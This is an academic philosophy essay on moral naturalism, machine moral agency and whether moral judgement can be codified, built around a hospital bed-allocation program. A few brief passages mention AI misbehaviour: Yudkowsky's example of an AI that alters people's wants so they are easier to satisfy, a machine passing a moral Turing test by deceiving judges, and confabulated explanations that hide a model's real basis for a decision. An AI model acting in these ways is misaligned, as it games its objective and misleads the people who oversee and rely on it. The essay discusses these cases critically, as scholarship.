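The claim about understanding is too strong. Jackson's technique replaces moral words with variables, which leaves a description anybody can read. As Elliott and Isserow argue, someone who understands the role of "right" in her own community's theory can also understand a theory that arranges the roles differently. The Earth doctor could learn exactly what the Twin doctor means. But she would then discover that he hadn't contradicted her, which still seems wrong.

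Freiman tries to answer the objection with Peter Geach's observation that "good" works like "big". A big ant is only big *for* an ant, and a good lens is likewise good as a lens. Freiman suggests that moral goodness is being good as a human being, and that human nature fixes the standard. If the Twin Earthlings are human, the same standard applies to them whatever they believe, so the two communities can disagree about it.

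The difficulty is deciding whether beings with different emotional temperaments count as the same kind. If they don't, a good Earthling and a good Twin Earthling may differ as a good lens differs from a good knife, and Earthlings and Twin Earthlings then have nothing to disagree about. The proposal also fits "good person" better than it fits "the right patient to admit".

### Whether the intuition is evidence about meaning

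Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that the two communities seem to disagree but denies that this is evidence about what moral words mean. Putnam asked readers to apply a word of their own when he asked whether XYZ is water. Horgan and Timmons instead ask whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as one of ours, and knowing how to use our word doesn't equip us to answer that. Many people can talk about elms, for example, without knowing what would make a word in another language mean "elm".

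Dowell supports this with evidence about how children learn to talk. An average child knows about 60,000 words by the end of high school, and learns many of them from a single encounter. In some experiments, children shown a familiar object and an unfamiliar one pick the unfamiliar one when they hear a new word. A blind child may recognise water by its feel and taste, while a child by the sea recognises it by sight, and both use the word competently. Children also learn moral words early, and it would be surprising if learning them required knowing which similarities between languages amount to sameness of meaning.

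Following Ruth Millikan's theory of language, Dowell suggests that competence with a word may require only that speakers can track the thing it refers to well enough in their usual surroundings. The word's meaning then depends on what has kept it in use, which speakers may not know. Since the thought experiment stipulates that different properties regulate the two words, a naturalist who accepts such a theory can conclude that the words differ in meaning, whatever our intuitions about the case.

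This convinces me not to treat the intuition as decisive. Horgan and Timmons claim only that such judgements are defeasible evidence, like a speaker's judgements about grammar, although Dowell can reply that we judge grammar in a language we speak. But Boyd can't dismiss judgements about translation entirely, because he supports his own theory by appealing to how we identify moral words in other languages. And even if Dowell is right about meaning, the two doctors still seem to disagree about something, and we need another explanation for this if the meaning of "right" doesn't explain it.

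### Disagreeing without meaning the same thing

Elliott and Isserow try to explain it by distinguishing disagreements, which are conflicts between people's beliefs, from disputes, which are people's attempts to put those conflicts into words. They imagine someone who thinks it acceptable to torture "conscious" beings for fun, but who uses "conscious" to mean "able to speak". Although this person and a horrified listener mean different things by the word, they still disagree, because only one of them thinks it acceptable to torture conscious beings that can speak.

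The doctors' dispute might work the same way. The Earth doctor believes that giving the bed to Q is right, in the Earth sense of the word, and also that there is most reason, all things considered, to give it to Q. The Twin doctor believes there is most reason to give it to P. These beliefs about reasons conflict even if both doctors' statements about what is "right" are true. So the naturalist can accept that the words differ in meaning and still hold that the doctors disagree.

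This works if both doctors mean the same thing by "reason". Elliott and Isserow consider a further case where the two communities' words for reasons differ as well. They answer that the communities' theories will probably have some conflicting implications about the non-normative world if they recommend different acts but connect with that world, including people's motives and behaviour, in similar ways.

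I doubt this is the right conflict. The doctors could agree about everybody's motives and behaviour and all the consequences for both patients, and still seem to disagree about who should get the bed. The reply therefore helps a naturalist about moral words who has a separate account of reasons, but not one who wants to explain all normative words the same way.

Other philosophers explain the disagreement as a conflict between the doctors' attitudes, as non-cognitivists do. A naturalist who accepts this explanation has to say why the moral disagreement involves more than that conflict.

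### Accepting that the communities talk past each other

Some philosophers advise the naturalist to accept that the two communities don't disagree, and to explain away the impression that they do. Rubin (2014), in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, considers two such explanations. Readers may have missed hidden details of the case, or their intuitions may merely reflect the limits of what they know. Rubin argues that the objection survives both.

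The first explanation is hard to believe, because readers are told outright that different properties regulate the two words, and the impression of disagreement persists. The second is more promising, for Dowell's reasons, but anyone who offers it should also explain why the same kind of information removes the impression of disagreement in the case of water.

Another possibility is to ask how much would be lost by giving up the intuition. Boyd describes a pessimistic scenario in which human goods can't all be kept in balance. The two stable ways to live each neglect some goods, and people's moral disagreements reflect their attachment to one or the other. To resolve these disagreements, they would have to recognise that they had been using moral words in two senses. Boyd concedes that this would refute moral realism as people ordinarily understand it. But he thinks each community would still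 be describing facts that don't depend on its theories in the way that social constructivists suppose. Clarke-Doane reports that Timothy Williamson, in *Good as Usual* (2025), similarly asks why a lack of disagreement should show that the two groups aren't both stating mind-independent truths.

The Moral Twin Earth objection doesn't show that there are no moral facts. Two doctors can both be right about the facts if one is describing benefits and the other is describing promises. But moral realists usually also want the facts to settle who should get the bed. On this view there are two sets of facts, and neither determines which set the doctors should act on.

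### "Right" as the name of one computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, has defended what may be the most literal version of the claim that goodness is an algorithm. He set it out in 2008 in blog posts including *The Meaning of Right* and *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Yudkowsky suggests that when people ask what is right, their values determine which question they are asking. Roughly, they are asking which act best serves life, happiness, freedom, fairness and everything else they care about, weighed as they would weigh these things if they knew more and had thought longer. "Right" names the answer to that question. Nobody can write the question out in full, but it is a definite computation, and people can get the result wrong.

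The philosopher Toby Ord asked in a comment whether this meant that people should do whatever they would try to do if fully informed. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI built to do what people want might change people so that they wanted something easier to provide. It would then have satisfied its instructions without doing what was right. So "right" can't mean whatever people's values favour at the time. It must name the particular computation that our present values specify.

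The bed program, whose formula ranks Q first, illustrates the difference. Suppose someone changes the program to score urgency alone, which puts P first. If "the right patient" meant whoever the program's *current* formula ranks first, the change would have made P the right patient. If it meant whoever the *original* formula ranks first, the right patient would still be Q, and the program would now be computing something else. Yudkowsky's theory works in the second way, with human values in place of the original formula. On this theory, a drug that made everyone enjoy cruelty would make people stop caring about what was right, but it wouldn't make cruelty right.

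In another of the posts, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, Yudkowsky imagines creatures who care above all about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They approve of heaps of 7 or 13, scatter heaps of 8 or 9, and quarrel about large ones. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, though the creatures can't explain this. Their quarrels therefore have answers, and a creature who approves of a heap of 91 is wrong, because 91 is 7 × 13. In Yudkowsky's view, however, the creatures don't disagree with humans about what is right. They could agree with us about which numbers are prime and which acts save lives, but neither species is moved by the facts that move the other.

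This seems plausible, but partly because the pebble-sorters care about nothing we would recognise as moral. Elliott and Isserow describe a similar community that calls acts "right" only if they involve vigorous exercise, and we are inclined to think that they too mean something else by the word. The Twin Earthlings are a harder case because they care about suffering and promises, as we do, but weigh them differently. If that difference would survive reflection, their "right" refers to a different computation from ours, and Yudkowsky must accept that the two doctors are talking past each other.

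Yudkowsky must also explain what happens when humans differ. He hopes that humans share enough psychology to be asking nearly the same question. If they do, Putnam or Nozick made a mistake in working out the answer. This assumption is close to Jackson's hope that moral opinion will converge, and it may be false. In a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that, on Yudkowsky's theory, a killer with different fundamental values who said "Murder is right" would be speaking truly in his own, slightly different language.

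Yudkowsky's best reply is probably to accept this and deny that it matters much. When we ask whether the killer's act is right, we ask in our language, and the answer is no. We can still try to stop him. There is no neutral language in which to ask which of the two computations is *really* right, so an account that doesn't answer this question isn't incomplete. This position is consistent, and it explains how a person, or everybody, can be wrong about morality. But a non-cognitivist will say that the moral disagreement simply is the conflict between our aims and the killer's, and that using "right" as the name of our computation adds nothing.

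The theory also separates knowing what is right from caring about it, as Boyd's does. Boyd observes that people usually learn how others are faring through sympathy, which also moves them to help, so someone indifferent to others tends to judge badly as well. But he allows that a nonhuman system could use a theory of human psychology instead and not care at all about what it found. If "right" names a computation, a pebble-sorter could write a program that ran it correctly and use it only to predict what humans will do next.

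## Judging a system good by its observable behaviour

A hospital can check which patients its program admits and what happens to them, but not whether the program means well. Some philosophers think this doesn't matter, because a system is good if its behaviour stays within acceptable limits. Floridi and Sanders made this idea precise in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They called it "mind-less morality" because it allows a thing to be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

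### Agents and levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders first ask which features of a system we are looking at. An *observable* is a variable with a definite range of values, together with a statement of what it represents. A *level of abstraction* is a chosen set of observables. A mechanic might describe a car by the condition of its engine and bodywork, while an insurer might describe it by its market value and the price of spare parts. Similarly, we can describe the bed program by its inputs and outputs alone, or we can also include its procedure.

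They then propose three marks of an agent, which a system has or lacks only at a given level of abstraction:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without a direct prompt from outside.
- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Suppose our observables are the four numbers that staff enter and the name that the bed program prints. At this level the program is interactive. It isn't autonomous, because it does nothing until somebody enters the numbers, and it isn't adaptable, because its formula stays the same however many patients it ranks. An agent must have all three properties, so the program isn't an agent and therefore can't be a moral agent.

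A more elaborate program might qualify as an agent. Suppose that every night it compares its past rankings with how the patients did and adjusts the weight it gives to chance of benefit. Staff who see only the entries and the answers over several months will find it interactive, autonomous and adaptable. But an engineer who can also see the stored weight and the instructions for adjusting it will see the program apply one fixed rule. At the engineer's level the program isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

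Floridi and Sanders accept this kind of result. Their example is Menace, a matchbox machine that Donald Michie designed to play noughts and crosses. Each of about 300 boxes represents a board position and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random, removes beads for the moves made in a lost game, and adds beads after a draw or a win. Eventually Menace stops losing. People who watch a whole tournament see it adapt, although looking inside the boxes reveals only a rule for adding and removing beads.

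It is strange that looking inside a system could stop it from being an agent. If neuroscientists could observe every change in a doctor's brain, they might be able to describe her learning as a fixed rule for updating her neurons, but she would surely still be an agent. Floridi and Sanders can reply that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. But then we need to know which level is right for identifying moral agents, and people can use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), for example, uses the same levels to show differences between humans and computers.

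### From agents to good agents

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. They imagine watching two entities, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both keep track of a patient's condition, change her treatment as new information comes in, and revise their methods after successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other a machine. Floridi and Sanders argue that if we can't tell which is which, we should accept that both are moral agents.

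This argument proves less than it seems to. Someone who thinks moral agency requires intentions will say that the security camera misses the relevant difference, just as a black-and-white camera may miss the difference between a red coat and a green one. Floridi and Sanders answer that nobody has direct access to anyone's intentions, so we should rely on what we can observe, and ask about intentions only when we want to know whether an agent is responsible. But there can be observable evidence of intentions. To find out whether H killed the patient by mistake, a court would look at H's messages, plans and training, which people can observe even though the security camera doesn't record them.

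Floridi and Sanders define goodness using a *threshold function*, which takes the values of the observables and returns another value, usually a number. People agree on a *tolerance* in advance. An agent is morally good if its actions never push the number above the tolerance, and evil if any of them does. For an email filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For a thermostat that monitors hospital patients, it could be the difference between the patients' well-being and the level the staff want.

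Suppose a panel of doctors reviews the decisions of the bed program that adjusts its own weights. The threshold function gives the percentage of the last 200 decisions that the panel would overturn, and the hospital sets the tolerance at 5%. If the panel would never overturn more than 8 of the last 200, the function's value never exceeds 4%, and the program is a good agent.

### Accountable but not responsible

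Most people would hesitate to call this program good in the way that a doctor can be good, because praising or blaming it seems absurd. Floridi and Sanders agree that praise and blame would be absurd, but they distinguish accountability from responsibility, which people usually treat as the same thing. An agent is *accountable* for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and *responsible* only if it also had the right kind of intentions. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father and marrying his mother, but not responsible, because he didn't know who they were.

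People can still respond to an accountable machine by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it from other systems, or deleting it without keeping a backup. Floridi and Sanders compare these measures to raising a river's banks to prevent a flood, which is not a way of punishing the river.

This approach is attractive partly because it is often hard to find a single person to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Therac-25 overdoses resulted from software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, overconfidence in the software and poor investigation of earlier accidents. If we can call the machine accountable, we can correct it without first working out how to divide the blame.

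Critics reply that Floridi and Sanders are describing something other than moral agency. Himma, in *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, treats accountability and moral responsibility as the same thing, and regards this as a fairly uncontroversial point about the concept of moral agency. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, writes that moral agents, as usually conceived, can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected by others to meet moral standards, and are responsible for what they do. A machine can pass Floridi and Sanders's test without having any of these features.

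Brey mainly criticises the broader view that any artefact, even a speed bump, can be a moral agent, but his reasoning applies here. He thinks a good concept draws attention to important things without hiding others. If "moral agent" covers speed bumps, it hides the difference between beings we can persuade and things we can only rebuild. He suggests calling anything that helps determine a moral outcome a *moral factor*. This seems to give Floridi and Sanders most of what they need. The hospital can say the bed program was a factor in a patient's death, and fix the program, without deciding whether it is an agent.

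(Language models make Brey's contrast less tidy, since people can argue with them in words. Whether the model is then responding to the argument, or only to the pattern of words, is a further question.)

Giving "accountable" a new meaning is fine if everyone remembers that it is new, but in practice they may not. Suppose the program wrongly gives Q the bed and P dies. P's family will want someone to explain what happened, apologise and perhaps pay compensation. If the hospital answers that the program was accountable and has now been modified, it is using the new sense of the word to answer people who meant the old one.

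Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements like this, in which responsibility is lost. They argue that ethics sinks result from how people choose to design technology and institutions, and that AI doesn't make them inevitable. They hold that only something that responds to penalties can be held accountable, and that people respond to penalties because they care about things such as their jobs and freedom. They recommend that organisations keep clear human lines of accountability and ensure that staff who use an AI system can verify that it is working correctly. Their recommendation is compatible with the difficulty of blaming one person for the Therac-25, because several people can share responsibility for an accident that none of them caused alone.

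### Johnson's middle position

One can reject the claim that computers are moral agents without treating them as morally neutral. Johnson, in *Computer systems*, gives five conditions that contemporary theories of action typically place on an act:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The mental states cause what the agent does.
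4. This has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on someone or something that can be harmed or helped.

Johnson thinks computers can meet the last four conditions, if we count their internal states as the causes of what they do. She thinks they fail the first because they have no mental states, and even if we called some of their states mental, they would have no intentions that came from freedom. She imagines two men with the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Only one forms the intention to shoot Mary, and Johnson explains the difference by the men's freedom to choose.

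She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, and says we can't know whether the unpredictability of some computers is like human freedom in the morally relevant respect. That is a reason to doubt that computers are free, but it doesn't support her stronger conclusion that they can never be moral agents.

Johnson's account of what computers are, if not moral agents, is more persuasive. A landmine can kill a child many years after a war. Nobody intended to kill that child, but the landmine differs from a falling rock because its designer made it to explode under pressure and a soldier chose where to put it. Johnson attributes the killing to the designer, the user and the device together. She says the same about a computer worm that learns better ways to break into other machines, since it learns in the way somebody programmed it to. She therefore calls computers "moral entities but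 not moral agents".

This view suits the bed program well, because somebody chose the formula, the hospital decided to use it, and a nurse enters the numbers. We can call the formula unfair, not just unfortunate in its effects, without blaming the program. Johnson also thinks that a level of abstraction that separates the machine from the people who design and use it is the wrong one for deciding whether the machine is a moral agent, even if it is useful for other purposes.

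### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested judging a machine's intelligence by whether people who exchange written messages with it can tell it apart from a human. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this in 2000 by restricting the conversation to morality. A machine passes this *moral Turing test* if the questioners can't identify it more often than chance.

A machine might talk well about morality but act badly, so Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered asking judges to tell a human from a machine using descriptions of their actions, with identifying details removed. But the machine could fail this test by behaving too well. If doctors sometimes favour patients they know and the machine never does, judges may soon learn to spot the machine. In the *comparative* moral Turing test, judges therefore say which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes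 if they don't choose it more often than the human.

The comparative test has its own weaknesses, as its inventors recognised. A machine could pass on average while occasionally doing something terrible. Requiring it to do no worse than the human in every comparison would fix this, but ordinary human behaviour may still be too low a standard for a machine designed from scratch.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to the test because it is based on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judges or by reasoning badly, or while behaving worse than it could. They recommend verification instead, with designers building systems that represent norms explicitly and make decisions in ways people can inspect.

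The bed program shows why it is attractive to inspect how a system decides. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it ignores the patients' ages, which a hundred sensible decisions wouldn't prove. The objection about imitation is less damaging to the comparative test, since a machine can pass that test by being better than people. But the judges still see only a sample of what the machine does, and have to guess how it will behave in other cases.

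We can verify that a program follows the norms its designers gave it without knowing whether those norms are good. Many current systems also contain no explicit norms to inspect.

### Leaving agency aside

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) starts from this last problem. Language models learn patterns from huge amounts of text, and their decisions depend on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of moral rules. Brophy assumes that these models are not moral agents and have no genuine understanding of morality, and asks what they would have to do before people could responsibly use them for tasks with moral consequences, such as running a driverless public bus.

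He proposes ten criteria. *Moral concordance* requires a system's outputs to stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses. The other nine concern whether the system notices relevant context, keeps to its values, acknowledges reasonable disagreement, withstands manipulation, deserves trust, accepts correction, explains its decisions usefully, works without constant supervision, and responds imaginatively to new moral problems.

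Brophy expects critics to call this "moral fakery". He accepts that the system would be like an actor playing a virtuous person, and thinks this is good enough if the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people often decide by intuition and make up reasons afterwards. He would therefore accept what he calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well even if it doesn't describe how the system reached it.

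It is hard to tell from a system's observed behaviour whether it will behave well reliably. Suppose a language model recommends giving a hospital bed to patient Q and explains that Q is likelier to benefit, but the recommendation actually depended on Q's postcode. The explanation justifies this decision, but it won't help the hospital predict what the model will do when the patient who is likelier to benefit lives somewhere else. Brophy hopes that a model's explanations will help developers find "moral bugs", but a confabulated explanation may hide the bug. So even people who care only about behaviour have a reason to find out what produces it.

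Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe also advise setting aside the metaphysical question of whether a machine is a moral agent. They think the debate over what moral agency requires has become confused and of little practical use. They suggest asking instead whether, and how far, people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible.

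In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) argues that people make both their machines and their moral systems, so nobody can simply discover what place machines have in morality. Bryson counts an action as moral if the agent has more than one option, society considers one of them better, and the agent can recognise this and act on it. She thinks people can program machines to recognise which option society considers better. But she argues that people shouldn't build machines that would need to bear responsibility, because the makers could then disown what they had designed.

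The practical question is more urgent for a hospital, and people can make progress on it while they disagree about agency. But it doesn't fully replace the metaphysical question, because whether to hold a program responsible depends partly on whether it can understand a complaint or care about a penalty. If it can do neither, that is a good reason not to hold it responsible. Philosophers were arguing about this kind of fact when they asked whether machines are moral agents.

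### Who sets the threshold

The bed program in the earlier example was good because the panel would overturn at most 4% of its decisions and the tolerance was 5%. If the hospital had set the tolerance at 3%, the same program, making the same decisions, would have been evil. It might also have been evil if the hospital had measured something else, such as the difference in admission rates between disabled patients and other patients.

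Floridi and Sanders say that people choose the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement. This is sensible, but it means their definition can't reduce goodness to observable behaviour. If "good" means "within whatever tolerance people have agreed on", then a program for neglecting disabled patients could count as good in a hospital whose staff all agreed to the neglect. We could still ask Moore's question, whether a program that meets the definition is really good, and the answer would be no. If "good" instead means "within the *right* tolerance", the definition avoids this result but relies on a moral word that it doesn't explain.

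A naturalist might try to specify the right tolerance in non-moral terms, for example as the one people would accept after the kind of reflection Jackson describes. But then the reduction of goodness would depend on Jackson's theory, with the threshold only a way of applying it, and the theory would face the same objections as before.

Choosing the observables is also a moral decision. If the only observables are the four numbers entered and the name printed, any threshold function must return the same value whether or not Q has refused intensive care. No choice of tolerance will fix this. Somebody has to recognise that consent matters and add it to the observables.

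The other tests also depend on moral standards that they don't supply. Judges in a comparative moral Turing test use their own views about which act is worse. Brophy measures moral concordance against widely accepted principles, but he also wants a system to challenge accepted norms when they are unjust. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although his society condemns it. A system trained on that society's writings might score well on concordance by condemning Huck. We can know that it should have scored badly only if we already know that slavery is wrong.

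Thresholds are still useful. An electrician can test whether a wire is safe without defining safety, as long as somebody has worked out how much current the wire should carry. Similarly, a hospital can agree on limits before it installs a program, check whether the program exceeds them, and switch it off if it does.

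## Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

A hospital needs moral judgement to choose a threshold for its program, or to see that consent should be one of the program's inputs. If somebody could write that judgement down as rules, the hospital could program those rules too. But John McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that what a good person knows about how to live doesn't fit into any set of rules.

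### What a kind person knows

McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person can tell when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. Besides noticing people's feelings, a kind person has to see when sparing them would violate somebody else's rights, and when those rights matter more. So real kindness requires a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single ability to recognise what situations require.

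McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best moral generalisations hold only for the most part. He therefore doesn't think this ability consists of deducing what to do from a principle, such as "comfort friends who are in trouble", and a fact, such as "my friend is in trouble". However carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong to her, even though she hadn't changed her mind about anything. She might miss a party to comfort a friend one evening and rightly leave a friend to keep a promise the next. McDowell thinks the fact that strikes her as important in each case reveals her moral outlook, and that no ranking of her concerns settles in advance which fact that will be.

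So far this is more an appeal to experience than an argument. McDowell thinks it should be obvious to "an unprejudiced eye", and he spends much of the paper on the prejudice, the idea that nobody can judge consistently without following a principle that someone could state.

John McDowell's reply comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. McDowell thinks we gain no confidence about what a pupil will write next by imagining, as we like to, that his understanding is a mental mechanism that guarantees the right continuation. Our only evidence for such a mechanism is his behaviour so far. We are confident because people share a sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends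 on this shared sense, we can't dismiss moral judgement as inconsistent merely because it does too.

This is a good answer to the prejudice, but it can't show that morality has no code, because adding 2 has one, and any pocket calculator can add 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that if arguments about rule-following counted against moral principles, they would count equally against principles wherever people use concepts.

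### Whether cruel acts share a pattern

McDowell made a related claim in a 1981 paper. A long list of cruel acts, each described in non-moral words, might include a slap, a joke, a long silence and a compliment. McDowell suggested that the acts may have nothing in common that someone without the concept of cruelty could use to extend the list. Philosophers call this idea *shapelessness*.

McNaughton and Rawling draw a comparison with tin openers in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no notion of purpose, so a physicist using only the language of physics couldn't say why these objects belong together.

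Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. On the weaker version, knowing the meaning of "cruel" doesn't give us a non-moral pattern that cruel acts share, but somebody could still discover one by studying those acts, as chemists discovered what samples of water have in common. On the stronger version, no such pattern exists. Only the stronger version would rule out a non-moral rule for cruelty, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell himself claimed only that supervenience leaves the stronger version possible.

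Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness is unique to moral words. Pain may be physically shapeless too, and functionalists about the mind can accept this because they define pain by its causal role. So even if cruel acts share no physical pattern, they might share one that a functional description would capture.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is the leading *particularist*. Particularists think moral thought doesn't depend on principles, while *generalists* think it does. Dancy's main argument starts from *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case but be irrelevant, or even count against an act, in another.

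Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. It is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is hardly a reason to do it. Nate Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) recounts another of Dancy's examples, in which having borrowed a book is usually a reason to return it to the lender, but not if you learn that the lender stole it.

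We can build a case like this for the bed program, which multiplies a patient's urgency by the chance of benefit. Suppose "benefit" means being kept alive, and some patients have refused to be kept alive by machines. A higher chance of benefit counts in favour of admitting a patient who wants treatment, but against admitting one who has refused it, because the treatment is more likely to keep her alive against her wishes.

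Could a program handle this by adding up fixed weights? Let refusal be 1 if the patient has refused and 0 if she hasn't, and let a, b and c be any numbers we like:

score = a × urgency + b × chance + c × refusal

Compare two patients who are alike except that one has a 0.4 chance of benefit and the other 0.7. Their scores differ by b × 0.3. If both want treatment, the second patient should score higher, so b must be positive. If both have refused, the second should score lower, so b must be negative. Since b cannot be both, no choice of weights works. A huge negative c would keep patients who refuse out of the bed but would still rank them in the wrong order.

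A rule that lets the features interact has no such trouble:

score = urgency × chance × (1 − 2 × refusal)

The bracket equals 1 for a patient who wants treatment and −1 for one who has refused. With an urgency of 6, the scores are:

| Chance of benefit | Wants treatment | Has refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | −4.2 |

If the program never admits anyone with a negative score, and Q has refused, the bed goes to P, who scores 3.6.

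A particularist could then offer a case in which Q was delirious when refusing. The refusal then doesn't count, and Q's good chance of benefit is again a reason for admission. A programmer can replace "refusal" in the formula with "refusal × (1 − delirium)", which puts Q back at 4.2. But if Q had signed the same refusal a year earlier, in perfect health, the programmer needs another term.

Reasons can change sides many times, but as long as the list of relevant features is finite, some formula will match the verdicts. For yes-or-no features, the argument is the same one that used eight types of allocation to show how supervenience yields a description of rightness. Ten features give 1,024 combinations, and a formula with at most 1,024 terms can match any pattern of verdicts on them. So holism excludes fixed weights but not rules in general. To exclude every finite rule, the particularist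 must also claim that the relevant features, or the ways they interact, are unlimited.

One of Dancy's replies is that if reasons vary like this, any principle that fit them all would be a "cosmic accident". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the generalists' answer, that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were the same property as non-malicious pleasure, it would be no accident that malicious pleasure doesn't count in favour of an act.

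The other reply is that a complicated principle no longer states a reason. The fact that Q hasn't refused isn't itself a reason to give Q the bed. It is what Dancy calls an *enabling condition*, which allows Q's chance of benefit to be a reason. A principle that lists enough of these conditions guarantees that there is a reason somewhere among the things it lists. Dancy sees no need for that guarantee, but a programmer who wants the right verdict does. The distinction between reasons and enabling conditions is real, and it matters for understanding why an admission is right, but a rule can preserve it. In the formula above, refusal adds nothing to the score itself and only determines which way the chance of benefit counts.

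### What learners pick up

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Michael Smith argue that our moral judgements must follow a pattern. They point out how closely these judgements depend on non-moral information. We might think someone acted wrongly in breaking a promise, change our minds when we hear that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we hear that many more people died as a result.

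People also learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to acts unlike any they have met before. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if right acts had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, a learner would have nothing to pick up from the examples, and we couldn't explain how she applies the word to new acts. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) discusses a second argument of theirs, that a word applies to things because of how they are, so shapelessness can't be true. This argument is less convincing, because each cruel act may be cruel because of its own features without all cruel acts being alike in some non-moral way.

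McDowell had anticipated the argument about learning. He agreed that children need remarkably little teaching, but thought it would be even more remarkable if they used a few examples to work out a universal formula that none of their teachers could state. He thought it simpler to say that, given a common human nature and way of life, this sort of teaching makes people sensitive to new kinds of similarity.

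Dancy, who answered the charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), has compared moral concepts to the word "and". We learn that "and" often joins two claims, but we also understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher", and "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker knows a range of uses for the word, and recognises new ones, without having a central meaning to compare them with. Likewise, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of ways it can affect what she should do.

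These replies show that a learner needn't have a formula in mind, but not that there is no pattern. People who understand "and" can sort English sentences into those that use it properly and those that don't, and whatever in their brains does the sorting is responding to something. However, the argument about learning shows at most that there is a pattern in the verdicts people learn to give. If our moral education is imperfect, or reliable only in fairly familiar circumstances, the acts that are *really* right might follow a different pattern, or none.

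McNaughton and Rawling can accept that reasons follow a pattern, even one as simple as people having reason to do something exactly when it would increase happiness. If Anne has a reason to read to Betty, she has it *because* reading would please them both, and McNaughton and Rawling think that a property that holds because of another must be distinct from it. A naturalist can resist this, since we might also say that the liquid in a glass is water because it is H₂O, without treating these as distinct properties. But even if McNaughton and Rawling are right, their argument shows only that reasons are irreducible. It leaves open that a program could identify every reason there is.

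### Three claims about rules

"Morality can't be codified" can mean at least three things:

- *No short list*: no set of principles that a person could learn and use gives the right verdict in every case.
- *No finite list*: no finite set of moral rules does so, however long it is. A moral rule says how things such as promises, refusals and harms bear on what is right.
- *No program*: no computable procedure can take a non-moral description of any case and return the right verdict.

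There is good evidence for *no short list*. Codes that people can remember keep running into exceptions, and holism helps explain why. Utilitarians may object that "maximise happiness" is very short, but even they usually recommend other rules for daily use, because nobody can trace all the consequences of an act in time to decide. Their principle is like the advice to buy low and sell high, which defines success but doesn't help an investor decide what to do today.

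The claim that no finite list of rules can capture moral judgement is much harder to establish. Particularists are good at finding exceptions to proposed rules, but it doesn't follow that every finite list has exceptions. Richard Holton has defended a version of the claim, on which some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. But Selim Berker has argued that if no finite rule describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it is unclear what it means to say that one of them "counts in favour" of an act.

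On the other side, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a person wise enough to judge reliably in all sorts of new situations must be relying on a finite number of considerations that interact in regular ways. Their critics reply that nobody is that wise, and that real moral skill may fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. The dispute is unresolved.

These arguments have little bearing on *no program*, which doesn't follow from *no finite list*. A program is a finite set of instructions, but the instructions needn't be moral rules. A program could reach the right verdict through millions of steps, none of which involves the concept of a promise or a harm. A finite moral rule also needn't be a program. "Treat every patient fairly" isn't one, because somebody has to judge what is fair.

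The infinite number of possible moral cases does not show that moral judgement can't be written as rules, since a short program can do any of infinitely many sums. Mathematicians have proved that no program can answer certain questions in every case, such as whether a given program will eventually stop, but nobody has proved anything similar about morality.

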